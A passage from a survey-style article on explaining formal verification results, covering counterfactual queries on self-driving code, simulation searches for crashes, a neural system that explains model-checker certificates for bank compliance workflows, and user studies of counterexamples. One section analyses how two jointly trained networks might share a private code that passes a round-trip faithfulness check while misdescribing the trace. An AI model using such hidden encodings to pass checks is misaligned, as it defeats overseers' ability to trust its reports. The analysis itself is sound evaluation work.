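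Judson and colleagues also asked each counterfactual query in the opposite form, "Would the car always have moved?", and got consistent answers. They report that both forms took nearly the same time, but this holds only for the faster queries. The query about the pathological car with a variable position took 166 seconds in one form and 280 in the other. Most of the difference arose during symbolic execution, which handles the same code and conditions in both cases, so the form of the question is probably not the cause.

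The solver was hardly necessary for the signal query. Without the logged signal, only two alternatives remain, and an investigator could run the program on both. The position query, by contrast, allows any value between 1.0 and 1.5. If the program stores the position as an ordinary double-precision number, that range contains more than two quadrillion possible values.

The position query also doesn't quite match the question it is meant to answer, which is whether the blue car would have waited if it had arrived first and the red car had not been signalling a turn, perhaps to "bait" the red car into passing in front of it. The printed query checks whether the blue car might stay still in at least one case, with the red car anywhere in the range and showing any signal. Judson and colleagues expected the answer to the bait question to be no for the standard car. But the query had to return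 yes, because its range includes the original position, where the standard car had already stayed still for a different signal.

The two queries together still distinguish the cars, but a "yes" for the pathological car doesn't prove that it was baiting anyone, since careful drivers also wait. The investigator has to look at the situation the query returned and judge whether the car could have gone safely.

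### A patient with the wrong units

In the other experiment, a program uses a decision tree to classify a person's risk of diabetes. The program expects weight in kilograms and height in metres but receives pounds and inches, so the body mass index (BMI) it calculates is about 1/700 of the correct value. It classifies a high-risk person who weighs 249.973 pounds as low-risk. soid confirmed this classification in 0.8 seconds and took 4 seconds to find a weight at which the program would classify the same person as high-risk.

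The decision tree is correct, so a method that examined only the tree would miss the error. In *soid*, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues conclude from the two answers that the missing conversion contributed to the misclassification. The answers alone don't show this, because a correct program would also classify the person as high-risk at some weight. The weight that the solver returns is better evidence. If the person were 70 inches tall and the tree required a BMI above 30, the weight would have to be more than 147,000 pounds, which would make anyone suspect the units in a way that "yes" alone would not.

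### An interface for investigators

To use soid directly, an investigator has to write the conditions in Python. For car crashes, Judson and colleagues built a web interface that hides the code and the logic. The user first sets up a crash by dragging cars around a simulated intersection and choosing how the blue car drives. The investigation then has four steps:

1. The user moves a slider to the critical moment in the log.
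2. Drop-down menus change facts about the cars, such as a position or a turn signal.
3. The user asks whether the blue car "might" or "would" move or stop.
4. The interface shows the answer, with the values of the changed facts if the solver has found an example.

Judson and colleagues describe the interface as suitable for people without technical training, but they report no tests of it with lawyers, regulators or anyone else. The choice between "might" and "would" is an obvious thing to test, because a user who confuses them could take one situation in which the car stops as proof that it always stops.

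### What the answers leave out

soid analyses the code that makes the decision, so it doesn't need a surrogate model. It also requires the program to be deterministic, so a single replay is enough to confirm a counterexample. The 2024 version does not support deep neural networks, which many driving systems use.

The log records what the car perceived, which may differ from what was there. If a reflection was logged as a turn signal, soid would correctly report that the perceived signal made the car move, and the investigator would need other evidence to show that the red car never signalled. Judson and colleagues also assume that the log is authentic and that the program they receive is the one that ran in the car, though a manufacturer could in principle hand over different code. In their experiments, the simulator supplied the logs.

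The tool has no model of traffic or physics. It keeps the car's surroundings fixed after the chosen moment and examines only what the program decides, so it can show that the car would have stayed still but not that staying still would have prevented the crash. Lawyers call this second question the "but-for" test. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction* (2024) addresses it with causal models. In its example, one car overtakes while another accelerates towards it, and the model shows that the collision required both actions.

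The investigator can also create situations that could never arise. Judson and colleagues deliberately let the user move a car without checking whether it could have reached its new position. If the program stores where the red car was a moment earlier, the new position may conflict with the stored one. The solver's answer would then be correct for the code but describe an impossible drive.

A later method, presented in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), does model the surroundings. It scores how strongly a car's behaviour suggests an intention to reach a collision. In an example with a pedestrian, the recorded run did not provide enough evidence, so the method generated counterfactual scenarios. The result depends on thresholds that the thesis calls "reasonable arbitrary choices". The thesis proposes that all parties agree on them in advance.

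*The Case for Negative Data* (2025) uses precedents instead of proofs. A model that processes images and text proposes alternative manoeuvres, retrieves similar drives and crashes for each, and compares the outcomes. On the paper's benchmark, the model identified 53% of preferred actions with precedents, up from 24% without them. Nobody has to translate the decision program into logic, but the method can't guarantee what a particular car would have done.

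### Searching a simulator for crashes

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit that looks for failures by running the whole system, including its cameras and neural networks, in a simulator. The toolkit doesn't need to analyse the code. The user describes a range of scenes in Scenic, a programming language that can, for example, place a car at a random point in a lane. VerifAI picks a scene, runs the simulation and scores how well the system obeyed the rule being checked. It can use the scores to choose scenes in which the system is more likely to fail.

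In one test, a self-driving car had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down car. VerifAI could vary the positions of all the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the self-driving car's speed and reaction time. It found a crash in which the broken-down car was orange. The neural network had failed to detect the cones in front of it, so the self-driving car changed lanes too late.

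A reader can understand this counterexample from a picture, whereas "agent1_pos_x = 1.376" needs a diagram and a legend. But a single picture doesn't prove that the colour caused the crash. VerifAI collects the failures in an "error table", with a row for each failure and a column for each feature, and searches it for recurring values. An engineer could also test this by rerunning the scene with a blue car.

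VerifAI can also explore variations on a real accident. In March 2017, a driver turning left hit a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, after stopped traffic had hidden the two cars from each other. Dreossi and colleagues simulated similar crashes with different starting positions to find out how early a warning from a smart intersection would have to arrive. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) uses language models to turn written crash reports into Scenic programs, with 2,000 random variants of each crash. Its simulated scenes matched the police sketches in details such as road layout, weather and vehicle position, but the sketches can't be used to check what a car's sensors would have detected.

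The cones may be hard to detect only because of how the simulator draws them. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check this by searching real recordings for scenes that match a Scenic program. An engineer can then run the system on the matching recordings and see whether it fails there too. For the orange car, this would mean finding footage of cones in front of an orange vehicle. The search relies on labels for each object's position and behavior, so a wrong label can hide a match or produce a false one. If nothing matches, the failure remains unconfirmed, but the engineer learns that the dataset lacks such scenes.

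As with the simulated encounters for ACAS Xu, a search that finds no crash doesn't prove that the system is safe. The number of failures is also hard to interpret. In another test, VerifAI varied the starting position, mass and other properties of a cart-pole, and the controller failed in 38 of 1,000 runs. The search used the controller's reward to look for failures, so 3.8% isn't an estimate of how often the controller would fail in ordinary use.

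*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines simulation with proofs to guarantee how often a system obeys a rule. One example is an emergency braking system that measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the middle of the three readings. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, the middle reading must be accurate too, even if the camera is wrong. A proof covers these cases, leaving more of the simulations for the rest. With the same amount of computing, this gave a stronger guarantee than testing the whole system in simulation. The guarantee still depends on the manufacturers' figures and on how well the simulated scenes represent real traffic.

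## A compliance workflow: putting a violating trace into plain words

An engineer can show a simulated crash as a picture, but a fault in an office procedure leaves only a list of names. Banks organise customer checks, transaction monitoring and settlement as workflows, in which every case moves from one named state to the next. When a workflow fails a formal check, auditors and compliance officers have to act on the result, and few of them read temporal logic. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, present a system from J.P. Morgan that turns a model checker's output into English. One of their examples is a trace that ends in a loop:

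InitState → RiskAssessment → ExposureCalc → LimitBreach → AlertGeneration → EscalationReview → back to LimitBreach

The example doesn't state the rule, which it calls only "the property". Suppose the rule is that somebody eventually closes the case after every limit breach, or G(LimitBreach → F CaseClosed). The trace breaks this rule because the case cycles through the last three states forever and is never closed.

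### Shortening the trace and marking the causes

The simplest way for an engineer to make a trace easier to read, before describing it in words, is to shorten it. In an example from *Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009), the checker extended its search 20 steps at a time, so the trace continued past the failure at step 12. Because the rule was a safety property, the engineer can cut everything after that step. A loop has no such cutoff, so the engineer has to look for a trace with fewer steps before or within it. *Causality for General LTL-definable Properties* (Caltais, Guetlein and Leue, 2019) mentions a method that finds the shortest counterexample, even for rules that refer to the past.

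A shortened trace must still be a possible run. Leaving out ExposureCalc, for instance, is correct only if the workflow can go straight from RiskAssessment to LimitBreach.

Beer and colleagues mark the places in a trace that caused the failure. They treat the trace as a grid with a true or false value for every signal at every step. A value is critical if switching it alone would make the trace satisfy the rule. A value is a cause if some change to other values would make it critical.

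The breach at step 4 is a cause of the failure but isn't critical. Without it, the case would still breach the limit on the next round, at step 7, and nobody would ever close it. It is a cause because, if all the later breaches were removed, the failure would depend entirely on this one.

Finding the exact set of causes is NP-complete. Beer and colleagues therefore use an approximation whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the trace and the size of the formula. It concentrates on the first failure, and the display also marks the start of any loop. On the compliance trace, the marks would be:

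| Step | State | Marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | InitState | none |
| 2 | RiskAssessment | none |
| 3 | ExposureCalc | none |
| 4 | LimitBreach | limit breached, case not closed, loop starts |
| 5 | AlertGeneration | case not closed |
| 6 | EscalationReview | case not closed |

IBM's model checker RuleBase PE shows these marks as red dots on every counterexample. Beer and colleagues write that the dots make counterexamples much quicker to understand, but they base this on experience with the tool, not on a measured comparison. The approximation can mark a value that isn't a cause, as it does in one of their examples. Because the method uses only the trace and the rule, it can't show why the workflow sends escalated cases back to LimitBreach.

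*Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. A sufficient reason is a set of observations that guarantees the breach whatever else happened. A minimal change is a set of observations that would have to be different for the trace to obey the rule. Neither set includes an unnecessary observation.

If the compliance trace had stopped after step 6, the sufficient reason would be that the case breached the limit at step 4 and nobody closed it at step 4, 5 or 6. The four minimal changes would be removing the breach or adding a closure at any one of those three steps. Every sufficient reason contains at least one observation from each minimal change.

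Real traces are rarely this simple. In one event log that Fionda and colleagues tested, the median case had 177 sufficient reasons, counting only the cases for which the program could list them all. If a tool displays just one, the reader doesn't see that it was selected from many. A minimal change may also be impossible. A case can be in only one state at a time, so closing it at step 5 would mean skipping the alert, which the workflow may not allow.

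### Grouping traces and drawing branches

The faulty loop can appear in thousands of traces that differ only in how the case reached it. Vick and colleagues sort such traces into classes by repeating three steps:

1. The program takes one counterexample and lists the facts about it that the user's chosen terms can express.
2. It checks that every run with these facts breaks the rule, and removes the facts that aren't needed for this.
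3. It excludes all runs that fit the remaining facts and asks the checker for another counterexample.

They tested this on a protocol for exchanging secret keys. Their program counted about 270,000 counterexamples before it ran out of memory. Using only the terms "equal" and "earlier than", it sorted the counterexamples into two classes. In one, Alice sends a message and an attacker, Eve, later knows the key. That description is correct but doesn't explain how Eve got the key. After the researchers added a definition of a replay attack, in which Eve resends someone else's message, the program produced a third class that described this attack.

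A compliance team would likewise have to define terms such as "sent back for review" to get useful classes. Because the method works on finite traces, it would also have to give the rule a deadline, such as 20 steps for closing the case.

Other rules need a branching counterexample. Suppose it must always remain *possible* to close the case. The loop alone doesn't prove that this rule is broken, because EscalationReview may have an exit that this run never takes. A counterexample must include every way out of the three states in the loop and show that none of them leads to CaseClosed.

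*Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples* (Rensink, 2026) defines counterexamples of this kind for CTL, a logic for rules about branching behaviour. Each counterexample is a part of the model that records which states are shown with all their outgoing transitions, so a reader can tell a state with no exit from one whose exit was left out of the drawing. Rensink has implemented a way to draw these counterexamples, but notes that the drawings help people only when the model is small.

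*ModelWisdom* (2026) presents a tool that colours violations, links each transition to the code that defines it, and folds away parts of larger graphs to make them manageable. It also uses a language model to summarise parts of the graph. The quality of such summaries depends on the model. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a review of the field, describes work on explaining counterexamples in which simpler language models did not produce adequate results.

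### From states to sentences and back

The J.P. Morgan system uses two small neural networks that its developers trained for this task. Its input, a certificate, consists of a verdict, the kind of check, and one or more lists of states. It processes a certificate in three steps:

1. A writing network turns the certificate C into an English explanation.
2. A reading network turns the explanation back into a certificate C′ without seeing C.
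3. An ordinary program compares the facts in C and C′.

The writing network can copy state names directly from the certificate. For each word w, it combines two probabilities:

P(w) = p · P_vocab(w) + (1 − p) · P_copy(w)

P_vocab is the probability of choosing w from the network's vocabulary, and P_copy is the probability of copying it from the certificate. The network also calculates p, which is close to 1 for ordinary English words and close to 0 for state names. Copying prevents most misspelled or invented names.

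For the comparison, a fact is a piece of the certificate together with its role, for example that LimitBreach belongs to the loop. If F(C) is the set of facts in C, then:

soundness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C′)|

coverage = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C)|

Soundness is the share of reconstructed facts that are correct, and coverage is the share of original facts that appear in the reconstruction. For the compliance trace, the writing network described the loop correctly but left ExposureCalc out of the path leading to it. The original certificate contains eight facts and the reconstruction contains seven, all of them correct. Soundness is 7/7, or 1, and coverage is 7/8, or 0.875. The system accepts the explanation as sound.

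Whether the omission matters depends on the rule. Readers don't need ExposureCalc to understand why the case was never closed. But if the rule required the bank to calculate its exposure before declaring a breach, an explanation that left out ExposureCalc would describe a violation that never happened.

### Where the 90% comes from

Rodriguez and colleagues tested the system on 420 certificates with 207 different state names. The certificates fall into 12 categories of 35 each, made up of six kinds of check with the verdict "yes" or "no". Some are proofs that a rule holds, so the results don't cover failed checks alone. The main measure is the share of certificates for which the reconstruction contains no wrong fact:

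| Method | Share with no wrong fact |
| --- | --- |
| Writing network, best single setting | 61.7% |
| Writing network, best setting for each category | 78.6% |
| Writing network, with selection among up to 37 explanations | 90.0% |
| Best pair of language models, one explanation each | 76.1% |

The settings control how the network searches for its next words and which saved version of the network runs. For some categories, including traces that end in a loop, the system uses one setting chosen beforehand on separate data. For the others, it writes an explanation with each of the 37 settings, has the reading network reconstruct them all, and keeps the explanation with the highest coverage.

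Without this selection, the writing network leads the language models by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to be sure of with 420 certificates. The language models had one attempt at each certificate. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that 37 attempts would be impractical, at about six minutes and 74 cents per certificate. At the same rate, five attempts would take less than a minute and cost about ten cents, but the paper doesn't test an intermediate number.

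The baseline used two models from OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-5.3) and two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5). All four have newer successors. Each model wrote explanations for itself and the other three to read, making 16 pairs. The pair with Opus 4.5 in both roles came first. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, came second with 74.2%, which suggests that the test doesn't mainly measure how capable a model is.

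Spelling errors are part of the reason the language models scored lower than the J.P. Morgan system. In one example, a model wrote "CounterPartyExposure" instead of "CounterpartyExposure", and the comparison counted the name as an invented state, though the capital P would not mislead a compliance officer. In the category where the checker found no violation within a fixed number of steps, the best language-model pair scored 43% and the J.P. Morgan system 100%. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the low score to invented and misspelled names. This category accounts for about a third of the overall gap, and a program that corrected small spelling errors might have closed some of it.

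The system learned to write from 48 sentence templates, four for each category. When the reading network received explanations produced directly from the templates, 96.4% of its reconstructions contained no wrong fact. The templates therefore did better, by the paper's own measure, than the network trained to imitate them. Rodriguez and colleagues object that templates are rigid and need new ones written for every new kind of certificate, but their network has a fixed vocabulary and needs retraining for every new field. Its score also fell to 82.4% on templates it had not seen in training.

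Human evaluation was limited. The workflow owners confirmed that the explanations were comprehensible and suitable for compliance reports, but a formal study with readers has yet to be done. An automatic comparison found the wording very similar to the templates, which is weak evidence that an auditor would understand it.

One printed example begins "Verdict: YES. Bounded model checking found an 11-step violation of 'the property'." In another category, "YES" means the rule holds, so an auditor who reads only the first two words could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The reconstruction test would not detect this problem.

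### What a successful reconstruction proves

Rodriguez and colleagues define an explanation as faithful if and only if the certificate can be reconstructed from it. Amrollahi and colleagues use a similar round-trip check for formal rules, which misses any error that both translations share. The risk of shared errors is greater here because the two networks trained together.

Suppose the writing network confuses the loop with the path leading to it, and the reading network makes the same mistake in reverse. The explanation would be wrong, because it would describe the case as repeatedly returning to InitState, but the reading network would still reconstruct the certificate perfectly. Training on the templates makes this unlikely because it also penalizes the writing network for departing from them. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule it out completely.

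They tested for a private code by damaging the explanations before the reading network received them:

| Change to the explanation | Share with no wrong fact |
| --- | --- |
| None | 61.7% |
| Two state names swapped | 17.1% |
| Words in random order | 6.2% |
| All content replaced with random words | 0% |

The results show that the reading network relies on the words and their order, but they don't rule out a private code between the two networks. If the networks had come to use "visits" for the path and "reaches" for the loop, shuffling the sentence would destroy that message too. A stronger test would give the explanations to a reader that had no part in the training, such as a person or a separate network that had learned only from human-written explanations. The paper suggests testing with such a network as future work.

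The language-model baseline shows that habits shared by the writer and reader can affect the score even when the two weren't trained together. Scores ranged from 71.4% to 76.1% when the same model wrote and read the explanations, and from 65.3% to 72.5% when one model wrote them and another read them. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that each model has its own conventions, which other models don't always interpret correctly.

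Selecting among 37 explanations adds another difficulty, because the same reading network helps to choose the explanation and to score it. If the network had a 5% chance of accepting any given wrong explanation, its chance of accepting at least one of 37 independent wrong ones would be 1 − 0.95³⁷, or about 85%. The real attempts come from the same model and are far from independent, so the effect is probably much smaller. Selection is still reasonable in everyday use, where the original certificate is always available for comparison, but a fair score would need a different reader.

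For the same reason, true faithfulness could be below the 90.0% that the paper calls a lower bound. The reading network rejects some correct explanations, about 3.6% by the template test, which lowers the measured figure, but it may also accept wrong ones, which would raise it.

Omissions are also hard to score. The explanation that left out ExposureCalc counted as sound, but 14 of the system's 42 failures were omissions too. In those 14, the remaining states no longer lined up with the original list, so the comparison treated some of them as wrong. Another 20 failures put a state in the wrong role, and eight misdescribed the structure, for example by presenting a loop as the path leading to it.

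Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't explain why the rule failed, because the certificate doesn't contain the rule. It lists the states that the case visited, and the decisive fact is that the case never reached CaseClosed. Compare two explanations:

- "The path goes from InitState through RiskAssessment and ExposureCalc to LimitBreach, then repeats AlertGeneration, EscalationReview and LimitBreach."
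- "After the limit was breached, the case kept going between alert and review, and nobody ever closed it."

The list of states would get full marks for coverage. The other explanation is more useful to an auditor, but it would lose marks for omitting the early states and gain none for mentioning that nobody closed the case. One remedy would be to require that the round trip also preserve the rule and the causes marked by Beer and colleagues' method.

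### Scoring the cause of the failure

Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, use a test that is closer to what a reader needs. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 explain eight failed traces from four chip designs. Before running the model, they recorded the clock cycle in which each check failed, the signals responsible and the type of fault. An explanation counts as faithful only if it gets all three right and makes no unsupported claims about signals.

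| | Original prompt | Improved prompt | Improved prompt, with hints for two cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct cycle | 4 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Correct signals | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Correct type of fault | 5 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Faithful overall | 3 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |

With the original prompt, the model named the right signals every time, yet most of its explanations were wrong. In longer traces, it sometimes gave the cycle where the signals first differed from what was expected instead of the later cycle where the check failed. It also used vague labels such as "timing error" when the trace supported a more specific diagnosis. A test that checked only the signal names would have missed these errors.

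The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the new prompt tells the model at which step the check failed, so giving the correct cycle no longer shows that the model found it. The prompt also describes the types of fault more clearly, and the two hardest cases needed hints written specially for them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues had no new traces on which to test the improved prompt, and all eight failures came from faults they had inserted on purpose. They plan to test it on failures from ordinary development work.

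A similar test for the compliance trace would check whether the explanation identifies the breach at step 4, the missing CaseClosed and the endless loop. A person would have to write the right answers for every trace, whereas the J.P. Morgan comparison runs automatically.

Both tests can miss an invented reason. Suppose a language model writes that nobody closed the case "because the reviewer was on leave". The reading network can reconstruct only the contents of a certificate, which has no field for a reviewer's absence, so the false claim could be lost in reconstruction without penalty. The hardware study counts only unsupported claims about signals, so it would not count this one.

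## Experiments on whether people understand the output

An automatic score can show that an explanation matches the model checker's output, but not that an auditor learns anything from it. "Understanding" can also mean at least four different things. For the compliance trace, in which a case moves between alert and review forever, they are:

- Finding the text clear: the auditor says that the explanation is easy to follow.
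- Stating what happened: the auditor can say that the case breached its limit and nobody closed it.
- Identifying the cause: the auditor can point to the rule in the workflow that sends reviewed cases back to LimitBreach.
- Choosing the right repair: the auditor picks a change that lets staff close the case, and not one that removes the alert but keeps the loop.

Someone can pass one test of understanding and fail another. The study of PolicySummarizer tested whether people could state what a policy exposes, but not whether they could correct it. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), an experiment on group recommender systems, gave participants three tests of understanding. They did best at spotting errors, though these questions had only two possible answers. Questions about how a change would affect the recommendation were difficult and took almost two minutes each,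 compared with less than a minute for the other tasks.

### Many explanations, few readers

Few researchers who design explanations of counterexamples test them on people. Of the 116 publications that Kaleeswaran and colleagues reviewed, 97 include some kind of evaluation, but only six include a user study. Most of the others apply the method to an example and describe the result. The publications present counterexamples in these forms:

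| Form | Publications |
| --- | --- |
| Diagram or other graphic | 54 |
| Modified trace, for example a shortened one | 35 |
| Text | 17 |
| Table | 5 |
| Graphic and table together | 5 |

In one of the six user studies, 17 developers analysed original and shortened counterexamples, and spent less time on the shortened ones. Saving time is useful, but a faster diagnosis is not necessarily correct.

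The review recommends different forms for different readers. Experts in both formal methods and the system can use traces or tables, which are close to the raw output. Engineers who know little about formal methods may do better with notations they already use, such as fault trees for safety engineers or marks in the source code for programmers. For people who know the system but no formal methods, the review suggests text in simple, restricted English that uses the vocabulary of their field and highlights the error.

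This advice is plausible, but it rests mostly on what designers wrote about their own methods, and they sometimes disagree. One publication calls tables much more readable than a model checker's usual output, while another considers them hard for people to read. A vivid form can also mislead. The designers of a tool for railway signalling chose text over animation because an animation would show two trains on the same stretch of track at once, and users might mistake that moment for the error.

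### Judging a rule without a counterexample

Counterexamples would matter less if people could see from a formal rule what it allows. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The participants read specifications for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The robots had to bring a flag home without running into an opponent. A specification was valid if at least one plan could satisfy it and *every* plan that did would win the game.

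Each participant judged 30 cases, choosing one of three answers for each. The specifications appeared as indented English text, decision trees, or formulas in signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and measurements to temporal logic. On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" could have expected to get 15 right.

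Participants preferred the English text, but neither the format nor the length of the specification had a significant effect on their accuracy. All the specifications were fairly short, though, with 17 to 49 symbols. People who knew formal methods tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.28), but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Those who didn't were slightly less confident in their wrong answers, but the difference was too small to be a useful warning in practice.

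Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly but were usually wrong about those that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An engineer who checks a robot's rules this way would tend to miss rules that allow dangerous behavior.

The experiment did not show participants any counterexamples, so it did not test whether one would have helped. One might have, because a participant who wrongly accepted a specification had failed to think of a losing plan that satisfied it, and a model checker could have supplied one. Siu and colleagues propose showing example runs next to specifications but did not test this.

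They reanalysed an earlier experiment by Greenman and colleagues, in which people trained in linear temporal logic judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula. Those participants were right more often, perhaps partly because they were trained and had only two answers to choose from. But they too were worse at recognising when a trace violated the formula than when it satisfied it. Readers may therefore need to be told that a trace breaks the rule and where it does so.

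*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports better results with the ASQ-IT system. Users write queries describing a behaviour in a simple temporal logic, and the system shows video clips of a trained agent behaving that way. Participants were good at reading and writing these queries, although some struggled with the notation for constraints and for relations between agents. Their task was also easier in one respect, since a query describes a scene to look for, whereas someone reading a specification must consider every plan it allows.

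### Whether the smallest example helps

Many methods shorten or simplify counterexamples on the assumption that this makes them easier to understand. *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output* (Danas, Nelson and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption on students in an advanced logic course at Brown University. The students used Alloy, a program that searches for small structures that satisfy a set of rules or refute a claim about those rules.

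In one task, the students had described a memory manager that frees a piece of memory once nothing refers to it. This fails if pieces refer to each other in a circle, because each keeps the next one in use. The students saw counterexamples that contained such circles, and had to write a rule that excluded circles of every length. One group saw only the smallest counterexamples and the other only the largest:

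| | Smallest | Largest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students in the group | 35 | 25 |
| Gave up and returned to Alloy's ordinary output | 28 | 10 |
| Excluded all circles | 3 | 2 |
| Excluded only pieces that refer to themselves | 3 | 5 |
| Made an irrelevant change | 1 | 8 |

The task tested whether students could make a repair, and hardly any succeeded with either kind of counterexample. So many gave up that the groups can't be compared fairly, but the errors are informative. The smallest counterexample is a piece of memory that refers to itself, which suggests a rule against only self-reference. The largest counterexamples also contained longer cycles of references, but Danas and colleagues suspect that the self-references stood out in the drawing.

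The log-in agent's two-step trace carries the same risk. A developer who sees the agent read a record right after the request might forbid reading at step 2, but the agent could then wait at that step and read at step 3. *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research*, a thesis based on crowdsourced experiments, also found that minimal counterexamples were helpful in some cases and harmful in others.

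Another task separated the cause from the repair. A set of rules defined a club for everyone connected to a cat named Kitty Bacon through friends, friends of friends and so on. No cat could be its own friend, and as a result Kitty Bacon could never join his own club. One group of students saw an "unsat core", a set of rules that together make his membership impossible. The other saw the "provenance" of his absence, meaning the rules that explain it in one particular example. All of them said which rules were to blame, and could name several, but could change only one:

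| Rule | Core: blamed | Core: changed | Provenance: blamed | Provenance: changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who belongs to the club (the right one to change) | 18 | 22 | 20 | 23 |
| What counts as a connection | 27 | 0 | 21 | 6 |
| No cat is its own friend | 14 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| No change | – | 5 | – | 6 |

Of the 28 students shown the core, 22 (79%) chose the right repair, even though only 18 had blamed the rule they needed to change. Of the 35 shown the provenance, 23 (66%) chose the right repair. The difference could be chance in groups of this size. Still, six students in the provenance group and none in the core group changed the definition of a connection, which would have broken another part of the exercise. The core also highlighted the ban on self-friendship, which the provenance left out. Danas and colleagues suspect that this seemingly unnecessary detail made students think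 about the rules as a whole.

Provenance did better when the researchers asked only for the cause. They trained 320 crowd workers on simple rules written in English and analysed the 192 who had understood the training. The workers had to name the rule that forbade a certain situation. For rules about an address book, 54% got it right with provenance and 18% with the core. For rules about a grade book, the figures were 73% and 43%. Although the provenance for the address book highlighted just one rule, almost half of the workers who saw it blamed a different one.

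### Near misses beside valid examples

A single counterexample shows what went wrong but not how close the situation was to being acceptable. Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, tested whether contrast helps. They recruited 848 people online and compared seven ways of displaying examples on three puzzles. After they removed people who hadn't engaged with the task, about 30 remained per display for each puzzle.

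The participants never saw the rules of a puzzle and had to work them out from 12 examples. In some groups all 12 were valid. In others, four were near misses, each of which broke exactly one of the four rules that participants had to discover, and carried a label saying that it was invalid. Participants then judged eight new examples. The table shows the average share they got right on the first attempt when they saw one example at a time:

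| Puzzle | Valid examples only | With near misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creatures that sing to each other while some eat | 69% | 77% |
| Creatures that cook for their families | 69% | 84% |
| A spaceship's route between stations | 72% | 76% |

The results for all three puzzles are in the same direction, but only the one for the cooking puzzle is statistically significant. Across the three puzzles, 22 people who had seen near misses judged all eight examples correctly at the first attempt, compared with six who had seen only valid ones. Showing several valid examples side by side made no difference.

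One display had a button that turned a near miss into a similar valid example. This display lowered scores on the singing puzzle. On the more complex spaceship puzzle, it had the highest average first-attempt score of the seven displays, but the differences there could be due to chance. The researchers also asked six students with Alloy experience to think aloud. Those with the button were the quickest to form and confirm ideas about the rules. Students who saw unrelated examples on one screen assumed they were connected and tried to work out how.

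Participants also read meaning into accidental details. In the singing puzzle, 30 of 224 people inferred rules from where the creatures stood on the screen, although the positions meant nothing. The arbitrary order number 0 in a solver's assignment could mislead a developer in the same way. Names also affected how well people did. The singing and cooking puzzles have the same logical structure, but people performed differently on them, probably because they already had expectations about parents and children. An explanation that works for one workflow may therefore work less well for another with unfamiliar state names.

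Dyer and colleagues measured whether people could learn rules and recognise violations, which does not quite match any of the four outcomes. An engineer with a failed check usually has the rule already and needs to find the fault. Still, the results support showing a violating trace next to a similar one that obeys the rule. Nine of the publications reviewed by Kaleeswaran and colleagues describe ways to generate the trace that obeys the rule.

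### Engineers with a raw trace and an explained one

*A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey and an experiment with engineers, the intended readers for many of these methods. Of 41 engineers surveyed at the car-parts maker Bosch, 21 said that finding inconsistent formal specifications was hard. Thirteen engineers with some knowledge of formal methods then took part in the experiment.

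Participants first analysed a model checker's raw output for an airbag system. After watching a video about the researchers' explanation method, they analysed a counterexample for a power steering system, this time with an explanation. The explanation listed the conflicting requirements in structured English, marked the faulty state, and showed that one of two control channels was "Passive" when it should have been "Master".

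Six of the 13 engineers thought they had understood the raw output, and 12 thought they had understood the explanation. An easier example doesn't account for the improvement, because the engineers said the steering system, which the explanation covered, was the harder of the two. Practice might account for it, since everyone saw the explanation last and there was no control group. Kaleeswaran and Nordmann (2021) acknowledged the limits of this design in *A User-Study Protocol for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, before the experiment began. Bosch had too few engineers with the right background for a larger experiment.

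The figures of six and 12 measure only whether the engineers felt they understood. The experiment also asked them to select the inconsistent components and requirements, describe the correct behaviour, give the reason for the conflict and propose a fix, so it covered all four outcomes. But the explanation already named the components and stated the correct value, so an engineer could copy those answers. The proposed fix is therefore the better test of understanding.

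Experiments on other kinds of AI explanation show how to avoid some of these problems. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), all participants given the same type of explanation answered the same questions about two new cases before rating how easy the explanation was to understand. Researchers can therefore compare how clear people found the explanation with how much of it they understood.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a study in which 131 people used explanations to improve a plan. The researchers randomly assigned 65 people to receive explanations from templates and 66 to receive them from a language model, and paid each person a bonus based on how good their plan was. J.P. Morgan's researchers could use the same design to compare their templates with their neural network, by asking compliance officers to choose a repair for a faulty workflow.
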